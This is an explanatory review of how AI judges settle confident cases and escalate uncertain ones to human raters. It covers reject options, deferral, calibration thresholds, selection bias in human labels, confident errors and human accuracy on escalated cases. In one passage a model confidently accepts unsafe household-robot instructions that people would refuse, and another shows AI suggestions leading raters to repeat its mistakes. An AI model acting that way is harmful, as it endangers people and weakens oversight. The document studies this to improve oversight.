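# Human feedback when AI handles the routine cases

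## How work is divided between AI and human raters

In machine learning, human feedback means people's judgements of what an AI system produces, such as which of two answers is better, whether a sentence is accurate, or whether a post breaks a site's rules. Developers use these judgements to train models and to measure how often a model is wrong. When companies first trained chatbots this way, people did nearly all of the judging. Now an AI system often settles the cases it can judge with confidence and leaves the rest to people.

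Suppose a company has 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with both answers in a pair replying to the same prompt, and wants to know which answer in each pair is better. It runs every pair past an AI judge, a language model instructed to compare the two answers. In one pair, a user has asked how long to boil an egg, and one answer gives a time while the other discusses the history of poultry. The judge picks the answer that gives a time on every run, so no person reviews the pair. In another pair, both answers competently explain a tenant's rights after a flood, but one is more cautious and the other more complete. The judge's preference changes when the answers swap places, so the pair goes to a person. If the judge settles 9,000 pairs this way and sends the other 1,000 to people, the company will have human labels only for pairs the judge could not decide consistently.

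Passing a case to a person in this way is escalation, which many papers call deferral. The escalation rule is the test that determines which cases are escalated, often a threshold on the judge's confidence. The 1,000 pairs are the escalated cases, and the other 9,000 are routine cases. "Routine" describes only how the company handled a case, and the judge's answer may still be wrong. A confident error is a wrong answer that the judge gives with enough confidence to keep the case, so no person sees it. Raters are the people who label, compare or judge.

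Researchers have divided the work in several ways. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) gave a pairwise judge a way to estimate when its preference is reliable, although their system sends doubtful pairs to a stronger model rather than to people. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that reserves human effort for the pairs an AI labeller finds hard. AI judges can also score a single answer or criticise it against a rubric. They are cheap, but *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) cautions against treating them as neutral measures. According to *SCOPE* (2026), even a small rate of wrong preferences, if systematic, can distort both rankings and the training signal.

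### What the human labels are for

The first use is training. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it, raters rank alternative answers, and the developer combines the rankings wherever several raters saw the same answers. The developer then trains a reward model on the result. A reward model takes any answer and gives it a score for how well it meets the raters' criteria. Further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score higher. (Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly.)

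The standard reward model turns two scores into a probability with a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry's work on paired comparisons in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z is 0. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will prefer A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because, as Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only the difference between scores matters. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, averaged over all the comparisons. The penalty on this pair is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the rater picks A, but about 1.31 if the rater picks B, which leads to a larger correction.

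Selection affects that average because a pair that no rater saw contributes nothing to it, unless the AI judge's label stands in for the missing one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the idealised setting on which much reward modelling relies, in which the pairs come from a fixed distribution and each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. An escalation rule violates the first assumption even if raters make no mistakes, because the pairs that reach people no longer resemble the pairs the chatbot produces.

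Developers also need human labels to measure error, because an error rate requires a reference label for each case, the answer counted as correct in scoring. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, assembled 1,918 sentences from a realistic distribution of the Gemini chatbot's replies to users, with reference labels from high-quality human raters. Because the sample resembles Gemini's ordinary output, an error rate measured on it is informative about that output. The same set also provides a human baseline to compare the AI against. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote of several raters 80.6%, and an AI rater with a search engine 87.7%. The AI rater's advantage was measured on that mix of sentences and might not hold on another.

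The last use is checking the raters. A manager compares a rater's answers with reference labels, or with other raters' answers, to see whether the rater is too strict or careless. If agreement drops from one month to the next, the manager can blame the rater only if the cases are about as hard as before.

A table of counts makes the remaining terms easier to follow. Suppose a rater checks 1,000 sentences for factual errors and, according to the reference labels, 100 of them contain errors.

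| | Has an error | Has no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags it | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Rater clears it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that have the property in question, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that the rater catches, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the remaining cases that the rater clears, 810 of 900, or 90%. Overall accuracy is 89%, and 47% of the 170 sentences the rater flagged had an error.

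Suppose the same rater now gets 100 escalated sentences, half of which contain errors, and that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is a generous assumption. The rater flags 40 of the 50 sentences with errors and 5 of the 50 without. Accuracy falls to 85%, while the share of flags that are correct rises from 47% to 89%, even though the rater is working to the same standard.

### From the reject option to AI feedback

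C. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case, meaning decline to answer it, and showed how the system's error rate trades off against its reject rate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no question. A mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c, which is below one half. If the probability of "yes" is p, answering "yes" has an expected penalty of 1 − p, which is lower than c exactly when p is above 1 − c. The system therefore answers "yes" when p is above 1 − c, answers "no" when p is below c, and rejects everything in between. If c is 0.2, for example, the system answers "yes" when p is 0.85 and rejects the case when p is 0.6.

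The obvious choice is to give the rejected case to a human expert. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey this literature in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* and list saved human time among the advantages, since people need to step in on only a small number of cases. They also distinguish two reasons for rejecting a case. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot work out the right answer for some range of cases, sometimes because the available information does not settle it, and more training data may not help. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike anything in the training data. Escalated cases can therefore include some that are ambiguous and others that are merely unusual, and a rater may find the unusual ones quite easy.

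Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, whoever then decides the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that a rejected case still needs a decision, and the person who makes it has strengths and weaknesses too. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on the non-pigmented kind. A rule based on the model's confidence would send those patients to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting non-pigmented melanoma, the model should answer despite its low confidence. In their alternative, which they called learning to defer, training tries to minimise the total loss, counting the model's loss on the cases it answers and the person's loss on the rest. When the person's loss is the same on every case, this is equivalent to ordinary rejection.

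Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a firmer mathematical basis for deciding when a model should defer to a human expert. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. Their training objective is consistent, meaning that its ideal solution is this policy. Their motivating example was content moderation as already practiced on Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filtered out the easily detectable content and a team of moderators screened the rest.

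The two approaches send human raters different cases, and neither sends a random sample of the work, which affects how to interpret a rater's record. Chow's rule sends people the cases that are hard for the AI. Learning to defer sends them the cases where they do better than the AI, so their accuracy on those cases could make them look better at the job in general than they are.

All of this work concerned who decides a case. A little later, AI also began to replace human raters in labeling data for training chatbots, mostly because it was cheaper. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF*, tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an off-the-shelf language model supplies the preferences instead of human raters. They credit the idea to Bai and colleagues. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of the course that accompanies his book, AI feedback became the default after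 some early debate about whether it worked. He estimates that one human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, and an AI label less than a cent.

The leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Lambert reads the later research as favouring a mix that sends the hard data points to people and most of the rest to AI. He also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates, that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. If that is right, an AI judge can repeat a systematic mistake with full confidence, and the pairs it gets wrong this way never reach a person.

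Oversight researchers are now testing the same division. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. For the 280 of 1,918 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, they used the human majority vote instead. The combination was right 89.3% of the time, against 87.7% for the AI alone, a modest but statistically significant gain. They present the method as a way to supervise AI systems that surpass human experts.

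Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, go further and let the AI learn from every answer the reviewers give, so that it escalates less over time. On four datasets covering language, vision, driving and robotics, their system needed 25% to 81% fewer human queries than the methods they compared it with. Their safety check corrects for the fact that the queries selected for human review can differ statistically from future ones. They also assume that the human answer is always correct, which is a strong assumption because reviewers get the difficult cases.

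### Different cases, or different judgement

Human labels can change under escalation for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Raters may see different cases, or they may judge the same case differently because of how it reached them.

The fact-checking study isolates the effect of which sentences are escalated. Raters judged all 1,918 sentences without help, and the researchers applied the confidence threshold afterwards. Majority-vote accuracy was 80.6% on the full set and 71.3% on the 280 sentences the AI would have escalated. Both figures come from the same ratings by the same people, so the nine-point gap is due entirely to the choice of sentences. The AI rater's accuracy fell much further on the escalated sentences, to 60.5%, which is why handing them to people improved accuracy.

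The published percentages imply that the AI rater was wrong on about 111 of the 280 sentences it escalated and about 125 of the 1,638 it would have kept. Its confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning that they roughly matched how often it was right, but more than half of its mistakes were still among the sentences it would have kept, because there were so many more of them. A developer who looked only at the human labels would have found fewer than half of the mistakes, and would have seen the AI fail on about two in five of those sentences.

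Measuring the second kind of change requires keeping the case fixed while the circumstances vary. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Each person saw 80 images, and wasn't told that an AI model had deferred all of them. The researchers randomly varied the message shown with each image. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with a note that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the note led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they did not test that explanation, and they doubt that this particular result would carry over to other datasets. The difference is small, but it counts against an assumption in most earlier work on deferral, that a person gives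 the same answer to a case whether or not an AI system passed it on.

If only the cases have changed, the human labels are still good labels of an unrepresentative sample, and a developer who knows how the sample was selected can, at least in principle, correct for it. If the raters' judgements have changed, reweighting the sample can't recover what they would have said while rating an ordinary mix of cases.

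Escalation raises three questions, and the two kinds of change affect each one differently. The first is whether a reward model that learns from people mainly on close calls still scores ordinary answers sensibly. The second is how to interpret an error rate, for the AI or for the people, when an escalation rule determined which cases people labeled. The third is whether raters keep the same standard for "inaccurate" or "harmful" after months without easy cases.

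## How the escalation rule selects the cases people see

Which cases raters see depends partly on how a company measures an AI judge's confidence and where it sets the threshold. Jung and colleagues examined both choices for pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot answers. Their system gives no verdict on a pair when even its strongest model's confidence falls below the threshold, and a company would hand those pairs to people.

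### Setting the threshold

Jung and colleagues found that the most obvious measure of a judge's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own verdict, was far too high. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority on 72.4% of pairs, and its probabilities differed from the actual rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked no better. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, the probabilities were slightly worse than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

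Their replacement, Simulated Annotators, has the model imitate five raters. For each one, the model sees five of the rater's past choices and predicts how that rater would judge the new pair. Its confidence is the average probability that the five simulated raters give to the winning answer. If they favour answer A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.7. With this method, GPT-4-turbo's average miss on AlpacaEval fell to under 10 points. Imitating real people may explain only a little of that gain, because the miss was still about 11 points when the researchers replaced the raters' choices with random ones. On summaries the real choices helped more, cutting the miss from about 8 points to 4.

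To set the threshold, the company decides how often it will let the judge disagree with people, say 10% of the time, and collects human labels for a few hundred ordinary pairs (Jung and colleagues mostly used 500). Starting from a very strict threshold, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs that clear it, then works out how high the true rate could plausibly be given the small sample. It keeps lowering the threshold as long as that upper limit stays within 10%.

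Suppose 300 pairs clear some threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 6.7% and the upper limit, at 90% confidence, is about 9%, so the company can try a lower threshold. With 24 disagreements, the observed rate would be 8%, but the upper limit would be about 10.4% and the threshold would fail. Once the company has its threshold, the judge keeps every pair on which its confidence meets that threshold and escalates the rest.

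The method used to decide which cases go to people can change the human workload several times over. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, Jung and colleagues aimed for 85% agreement with people. Taking GPT-4's own probabilities at face value settled 95.2% of the pairs but reached the target in only 0.1% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Their calibrated system settled 63.2% of the pairs and reached the target in 91.0% of the splits. It would therefore leave about 37 pairs in 100 for people to judge, compared with about 5 when GPT-4's probabilities are taken at face value.

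The careful rule comes with a guarantee:

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here λ is the threshold and α is the tolerated rate of disagreement. The statement holds with a probability of at least 90%, and it can fail if the calibration pairs are unrepresentative by chance. It covers only the average over the pairs the judge keeps, so the judge can do much worse on one kind of pair if it does better on others. It also concerns agreement with the majority of raters, or with a single rater where the dataset has only one, and raters can be wrong. It assumes that future pairs resemble the calibration pairs. Jung and colleagues tested this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and evaluating on answers from another, and the method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. They did not test a change in what users ask about, which could be harder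 for the method to handle.

*SCOPE* estimates confidence with less computation, by running the judge twice with the answers in opposite orders and averaging the two probabilities. If the judge gives A a 0.9 probability of being the better answer when A comes first, and 0.3 when A comes second, the average is 0.6. The high first probability came mostly from the order, so the pair is likely to go to a person. With a target of at most 10% error among accepted verdicts, the observed error was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and dataset in the main experiments. But the share of verdicts accepted varied widely. A small Qwen model kept only 25% of the pairs on one benchmark, while a larger one kept 98% on another. Two companies with the same error target could therefore send people very different samples.

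Both methods need human labels from the ordinary mix of cases to set the threshold, so at that stage people judge some cases of the kind the AI will later handle. The number of labels needed can be large. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (2022) derives how much human-labelled validation data such a system needs to guarantee the quality of its machine labels, and describes the amount as a hidden downside. If the company labels this data once and then relies on the rule, every later human label comes from an escalated case.

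### What selection does to the mix

A short formula describes the cases that reach people. Let p(x) be the share of all cases that are of type x, and e(x) the probability that the rule escalates a case of that type. The share of type x among the escalated cases is

q(x) = p(x)e(x) / Σ p(x′)e(x′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all types and equals the overall escalation rate. A type becomes more common in the queue if the rule escalates it more often than average, and less common if less often. The following invented example has three types of prompt, and the rule escalates 12% of pairs overall.

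| Type of prompt | Share of all pairs | Chance of escalation | Share of escalated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Request for advice | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Request for a poem | 10% | 60% | 50% |

Poems make up a tenth of the work and half of the queue. A developer who knows the escalation rates can undo this by giving each label a weight of 1/e(x), which is 5 for advice and about 1.7 for poems. The weighted labels then have the original ratio of three advice pairs to each poem pair. (If the rule picks out the hardest advice pairs, this restores the amount of advice but not the usual spread of easy and hard advice.)

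Weighting cannot make up for the missing human labels on factual questions. Their e(x) is 0, so 1/e(x) is undefined, and there are no labels to weight. The developer could assume that people judge factual answers much as they judge advice, but couldn't test that assumption with the human labels. A hard threshold makes e(x) 0 for every routine case. Sending people even a small random share of the routine cases would make e(x) greater than 0 for all cases.

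Breast cancer screening shows the same effect on prevalence. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, ran a commercial AI system on 99,489 past examinations from BreastScreen Norway, the national screening programme. Two radiologists had already read each one, and screening had found 688 cancers, a prevalence of 0.69%. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the researchers asked what would have happened if nobody had read those that scored 1 to 5.

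The rule would have removed 55,150 examinations (55.4%) from the radiologists' queue, including 15 of the 688 cancers. The remaining 44,339 examinations would have included 673 cancers, a prevalence of 1.52%. That is about 2.2 times the original prevalence, because the queue would have kept 97.8% of the cancers but only 44.6% of the examinations. Stricter rules raise prevalence further. If radiologists read only the examinations with a score of 10, about 5.9% would contain a screen-detected cancer, more than eight times the original prevalence.

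About one in 3,700 of the removed examinations contained one of those 688 cancers, a very good result for the AI. Scores 1 to 5 also included 44 of the 195 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening that missed them or took place before they were visible. The radiologists had not caught those 44 at screening either, so they do not count against the triage in the same way, but they show that a count of missed cases depends on how people find out about them.

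Prevalence rises here because the rule removes the examinations that look healthy and keeps the ones that look most suspicious. A content moderation system might automatically delete obvious violations as well as approve posts that are clearly acceptable. Prevalence in the moderators' queue could then go up or down.

### Why a case ends up with a person

Low confidence has several causes, and they make for different work. Zhang and colleagues give a way to separate them. For a yes-or-no question, let p_A be the AI's probability of "yes" and let Y be the human label, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The expected squared gap between the two splits exactly into four parts:

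E[(p_A − Y)²] = E[p_H(1 − p_H)] + E[(p_H − p_D)²] + E[(p_D − p_B)²] + (p_B − p_A)²

In this formula, p_H is the true probability that a human answers "yes" on the case, p_D is the best estimate of that probability from one set of human labels, and p_B is the average of p_D over all the sets of labels the developer might have collected.

The first term is ambiguity. It is 0.25 when people are equally likely to say "yes" or "no", and about 0.01 when 99% would say "yes". Training cannot remove it. The second term is the error left by the developer's limited data and imperfect model, and the third is what the AI could learn from more labels on similar cases. The last term is systematic bias, a gap between the AI's answer and the human one that does not depend on which labels the developer happened to collect. If people would almost certainly say "no" and the AI gives "yes" a probability of 0.98,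 the bias term is close to its maximum, yet the AI does not escalate the case.

Good evidence suggests that ambiguous cases are common among those that AI judges decline to decide. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On the pairs their system settled, an average of 90.2% of raters sided with the majority, against 81.5% on the pairs it left unsettled. With three raters, the majority can never be smaller than two thirds, so both figures overstate how much people agree. Neither similarity in wording nor difference in length varied significantly between the two groups, so the system was not simply using those features to decide which pairs to leave unsettled.

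Other escalated cases have a clear answer that the AI has not learned to find. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, studied JEV, an inexpensive AI judge that returns a verdict and probabilities without an explanation, and escalated its doubtful cases to GPT-6, a stronger model. When JEV's confidence was below 0.6, it got 96 items wrong. GPT-6 got 63 of those right, so most of them were evidently not matters of taste. JEV did about as well as GPT-6 when it could tell the verdict directly from the text, as with a rude or unsupported answer, but on logic puzzles it was right 68.4% of the time, against 95.9% for GPT-6. A person who receives such a puzzle may need time and skill to find the correct answer.

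Rare types of case also collect in the queue. In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues sorted driving scenarios into six groups. The two groups in which a quick simulation predicted a collision less than a second away made up 17% of a test panel of 2,000 scenarios. The published query rates imply that they accounted for about 42% of the queries. (The "human" in this test was actually a more expensive simulation.)

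Finally, some items are faulty. The question may have no right answer, the text may stop halfway, or the reference label may be wrong. Li and colleagues took a subset of 240 fact-checking items and had a person check the ones that JEV or GPT-6 had missed. Both judges had missed 26 of the items, and on 24 of those the evidence did not support the reference label. A person's low score on escalated cases may therefore be due to wrong reference labels as much as to the person's own mistakes.

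Changes to the system alter the mix of cases people see. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when it is unsure and flags a case for human review only if it is still uncertain after the search. As a result, people should see fewer cases that a quick search would settle, and a larger share of ambiguous and faulty ones.

CARE, the system that Zhang and colleagues built around their four-part formula, changes the queue continuously. It uses each human answer to correct the AI on similar cases, so a correction at one road junction also affects the AI's predictions at others like it. It then recalculates its confidence and checks it against a threshold that varies from case to case. To correct for selection, the check weights past answers, using the 1/e(x) weights above in the simplest version. A case goes to a person if it fails the check or if the answer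 would be especially useful for learning, and in the experiments a single rule applied both conditions.

The 25% to 81% reduction in human queries came from comparing CARE with methods that lacked some of these parts. On hate speech, where the reference answers did come from people, the researchers tested eight detectors, aiming for at most 5% error in the final decisions. CARE queried people on 16% to 30% of the posts, while a fixed threshold in the style of Jung and colleagues queried them on 36% to 71%. Average error ranged from 3.7% to 5.3% across the detectors, so it slightly exceeded the target for at least one of them. Savings in practice could be smaller if raters often disagree on the posts they receive.

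The queue also shrank as CARE learned. With one of the detectors, CARE asked people about 41.4% of the first 500 posts and 16.8% of the last 500. The formula for the mix still applies, but e(x) changes over time. A rater who stays for the whole period starts with many posts the AI could learn to handle and ends with the posts it could not learn to handle.

### The errors nobody sees

In an invented example used from here on, an AI system receives 10,000 cases. It keeps 8,500 as routine and gets 4% of them wrong. It escalates the other 1,500, of which it would have gotten 40% wrong. People would get 6% of the routine cases wrong if they saw them, and they get 25% of the escalated ones wrong.

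| | Cases | AI errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,500 | 340 | 510 |
| Escalated | 1,500 | 600 | 375 |
| All | 10,000 | 940 | 885 |

Under the rule, the AI makes 340 errors on the routine cases and people make 375 on the escalated ones, or 715 in total. If the AI had the final say on every case, it would also make 600 errors on the escalated ones, and people working alone would also make 510 on the routine ones. The rule produces fewer errors than either would make alone, so a company might reasonably adopt it. The human error rates are assumptions, and studies that measured people's accuracy on escalated cases give a range of figures.

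The 340 confident errors make up 36% of the mistakes the AI would make on the 10,000 cases. They look the same to the developer as the 8,160 routine cases the AI got right. If the company trains its next model on the AI's labels for routine cases, all 340 go into the training data as correct answers.

The size of this hidden share depends on the judge. Li and colleagues calculated the share of each judge's mistakes made with a confidence of 0.9 or more. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, it was 12% for JEV, 25% for GPT-6 and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was more accurate than JEV overall, but roughly 30 of its 44 mistakes would have passed a threshold of 0.9, against 9 of JEV's 75. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because a company should set a separate threshold for each judge. Even so, a more accurate judge does not necessarily leave fewer errors unreviewed.

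A second AI judge may also miss these confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had three stronger language models judge cases on which JEV had been confidently wrong. On 82 of 83 cases, the middle verdict of the three was the same wrong answer. The models may share a blind spot, or some of the reference labels may be wrong, as they were in the fact-checking items above. The models' agreement can't show which explanation is right, and under an ordinary escalation rule no person would review these cases.

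Confident errors can also affect some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence is high enough in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text on which models were known to learn misleading shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

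On every dataset, average accuracy rose as the models answered fewer cases. Accuracy rose much less for the worst-performing group, and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, a language dataset, cutting the share of answered cases from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, where the models identified hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model answered fewer cases. Within that group, the more confident the model was, the more likely it was to be wrong. People then see the cases on which the model is unsure, including many it would have got right, but don't see its confident mistakes.

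The overall error rate in the running example can hide the same problem. Suppose 500 of the 8,500 routine cases are posts in a dialect the AI handles badly, and it gets 30% of them wrong, which accounts for 150 of the 340 errors. The error rate on the other 8,000 cases is then about 2.4%, and the overall rate on routine cases is still 4%. A guarantee that the AI makes at most 5% errors on the cases it keeps would hold despite the 30% error rate on the dialect posts.

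Jones and colleagues chose datasets with known shortcuts and used classifiers much older than today's AI judges, so the size of these gaps may not carry over. But the mechanism does not depend on the type of model, and Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their driving test. A fixed threshold with a 5% error target missed that target in the two groups of scenarios where the quick simulation predicted no collision. The AI rated those scenarios safe with high confidence and was wrong on about 6% to 7% of them. CARE kept errors below 5% in all six groups because it learned to correct the AI's confidence in each one.

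Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to reach similar accuracy in every group before applying any threshold. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy for all groups. The training method requires a group label for each example, and developers often lack these labels.

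## How accurate people are on the cases AI passes to them

In the invented example above, people get 25% of escalated cases wrong. Published error rates range from about 15% to more than 70%, depending on the task, the raters and what they see alongside each case.

### Fact-checking with and without help

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the majority vote was right on about 200 of the 280 escalated sentences and the AI on about 169. Those 30 or so extra correct answers account for the whole gain from escalation. People could not have added much more, because about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes were among the sentences it kept. If raters had judged every escalated sentence perfectly, combined accuracy would have been about 93.5%, compared with the actual 89.3%. (The counts and the 93.5% are calculations from the published percentages.)

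The researchers recruited 475 people through Prolific, a site for online studies, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The reference label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three specially trained raters who had judged it separately. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they scored, so 89.3% is probably a little high. A range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, which suggests the gain was not just due to a lucky choice of threshold.

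A second round tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. For each sentence, the AI had listed the factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and a tenth group saw none of it. Individual raters in the tenth group were right 67.3% of the time. Those who saw the search results and quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other form of help made a statistically significant difference. Raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts did slightly worse than the unassisted group, at 64.9%.

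Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right makes the reason clearer. Unassisted raters scored 71.3% where the AI was right and 61.5% where it was wrong. Raters given quotations scored 79.3% and 64.0%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% where the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. These raters were partly repeating the AI's opinion, which defeats the purpose of asking a person. Offering a bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate work left overall accuracy about the same, and raters who saw the full reasoning still repeated the AI's mistakes.

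The researchers then collected more ratings from people shown quotations and took majority votes. The vote was right on 84.5% of the escalated sentences, which raised combined accuracy to 91.3%. But people who had taken part before could join this round, and practice mattered a lot. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Combined accuracy was then 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, so some of the earlier benefit of the quotations may have come from practice. Showing these more experienced raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on escalated sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

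It is less clear how much the majority vote improved, because the paper gives two figures for the first round, 80.6% and 84.7%. The figure for the last round is 85.8%.

All the figures below are for the same 280 sentences.

| Who judged the sentences | Share right |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% |
| Individuals, two opposing AI arguments | 64.9% |
| Individuals, no help | 67.3% |
| Individuals, search results and quotations | 73.3% |
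| Practised individuals, full AI output | 70.0% |
| Practised individuals, no help | 74.1% |
| Majority vote, no help | 71.3% |
| Majority vote, quotations, some raters practised | 84.5% |

The human error rate on these sentences could be 35% or 16%, depending on the row. A company that reports such a rate needs to state how many people voted on each case, how experienced they were and what help they had.

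### When people do no better than the AI

Lay raters are fairly well suited to fact-checking, since a patient person with a search engine can often find the answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. They selected the 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. On the part of that set held back for testing, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people 28.4%, so passing these questions to people would have made the results worse.

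Some questions are hard for an AI because they are hard for nearly everyone. The set included graduate-level science and items from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, on which the majority vote of lay raters was right 12.5% of the time. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, their accuracy on the questions where the AI had low confidence rose to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's, mostly because they adopted its correct suggestions. Their accuracy did not improve significantly on questions the AI got wrong. Across the larger test set, combining people's and the AI's answers by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the AI alone.

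The largest study of this kind, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the group's. Without help, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3%.

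People and the AI often made different mistakes. People alone were right on 12.7% of items, and Sonnet alone on 15.5%. The paper reports these two shares, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

If a rule could always pick whichever side was right, it would score 78.0%, nearly 13 points more than the AI alone. The accuracy of a real escalation rule is

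combined accuracy = AI accuracy + P(escalated, only people right) − P(escalated, only AI right)

If the rule escalates a random half of the items, accuracy falls by 1.4 points, because it gains half of the 12.7 points from items that only people get right and loses half of the 15.5 points from items that only the AI gets right. To do better than the AI alone, the rule must escalate more of the first group than the second. Spotting the AI's mistakes is not quite enough, because those mistakes make up 34.7 points, and people also get 22.0 of them wrong.

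The models' stated confidence was a weak guide to whether their answers were right. Sonnet stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was 68%. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing, with several routing rules for each. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people or AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

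That is a demanding comparison, since a company may not know in advance whether people or the AI will do better on a new task. Some combinations did help. One chose between Sonnet and unassisted people based on how consistent each side's answers were. Across all test items, it was 0.9 points more accurate than Sonnet alone, a small part of the possible gain of about 12 points.

Some of the missed gain came from confident errors. On the household robot tasks, Sonnet accepted 39 unsafe instructions that people would have refused, and did so in all five of its sampled answers. The rule that compared consistency kept Sonnet's answer every time. Sonnet's uncertainty also did not reliably identify which items people could do better. When its five answers were split on cultural knowledge questions, people alone were right on 33 and Sonnet alone on 17. When they were split on a set of reasoning puzzles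 and language questions, people alone were right on 11 and Sonnet alone on 17.

Help from the AI made people worse at catching its mistakes. One assistant showed raters up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. Raters' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items it got wrong. The share of all items on which people would correct Sonnet therefore dropped from 12.7% to about 7%. When the AI's top candidate was wrong, raters seldom picked a correct alternative, even though they didn't know which candidate was on top. On the deception dataset, they did so in only 11% of such cases. A second assistant, based on Gemini, divided each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers in which it had high confidence. With its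 help, human accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

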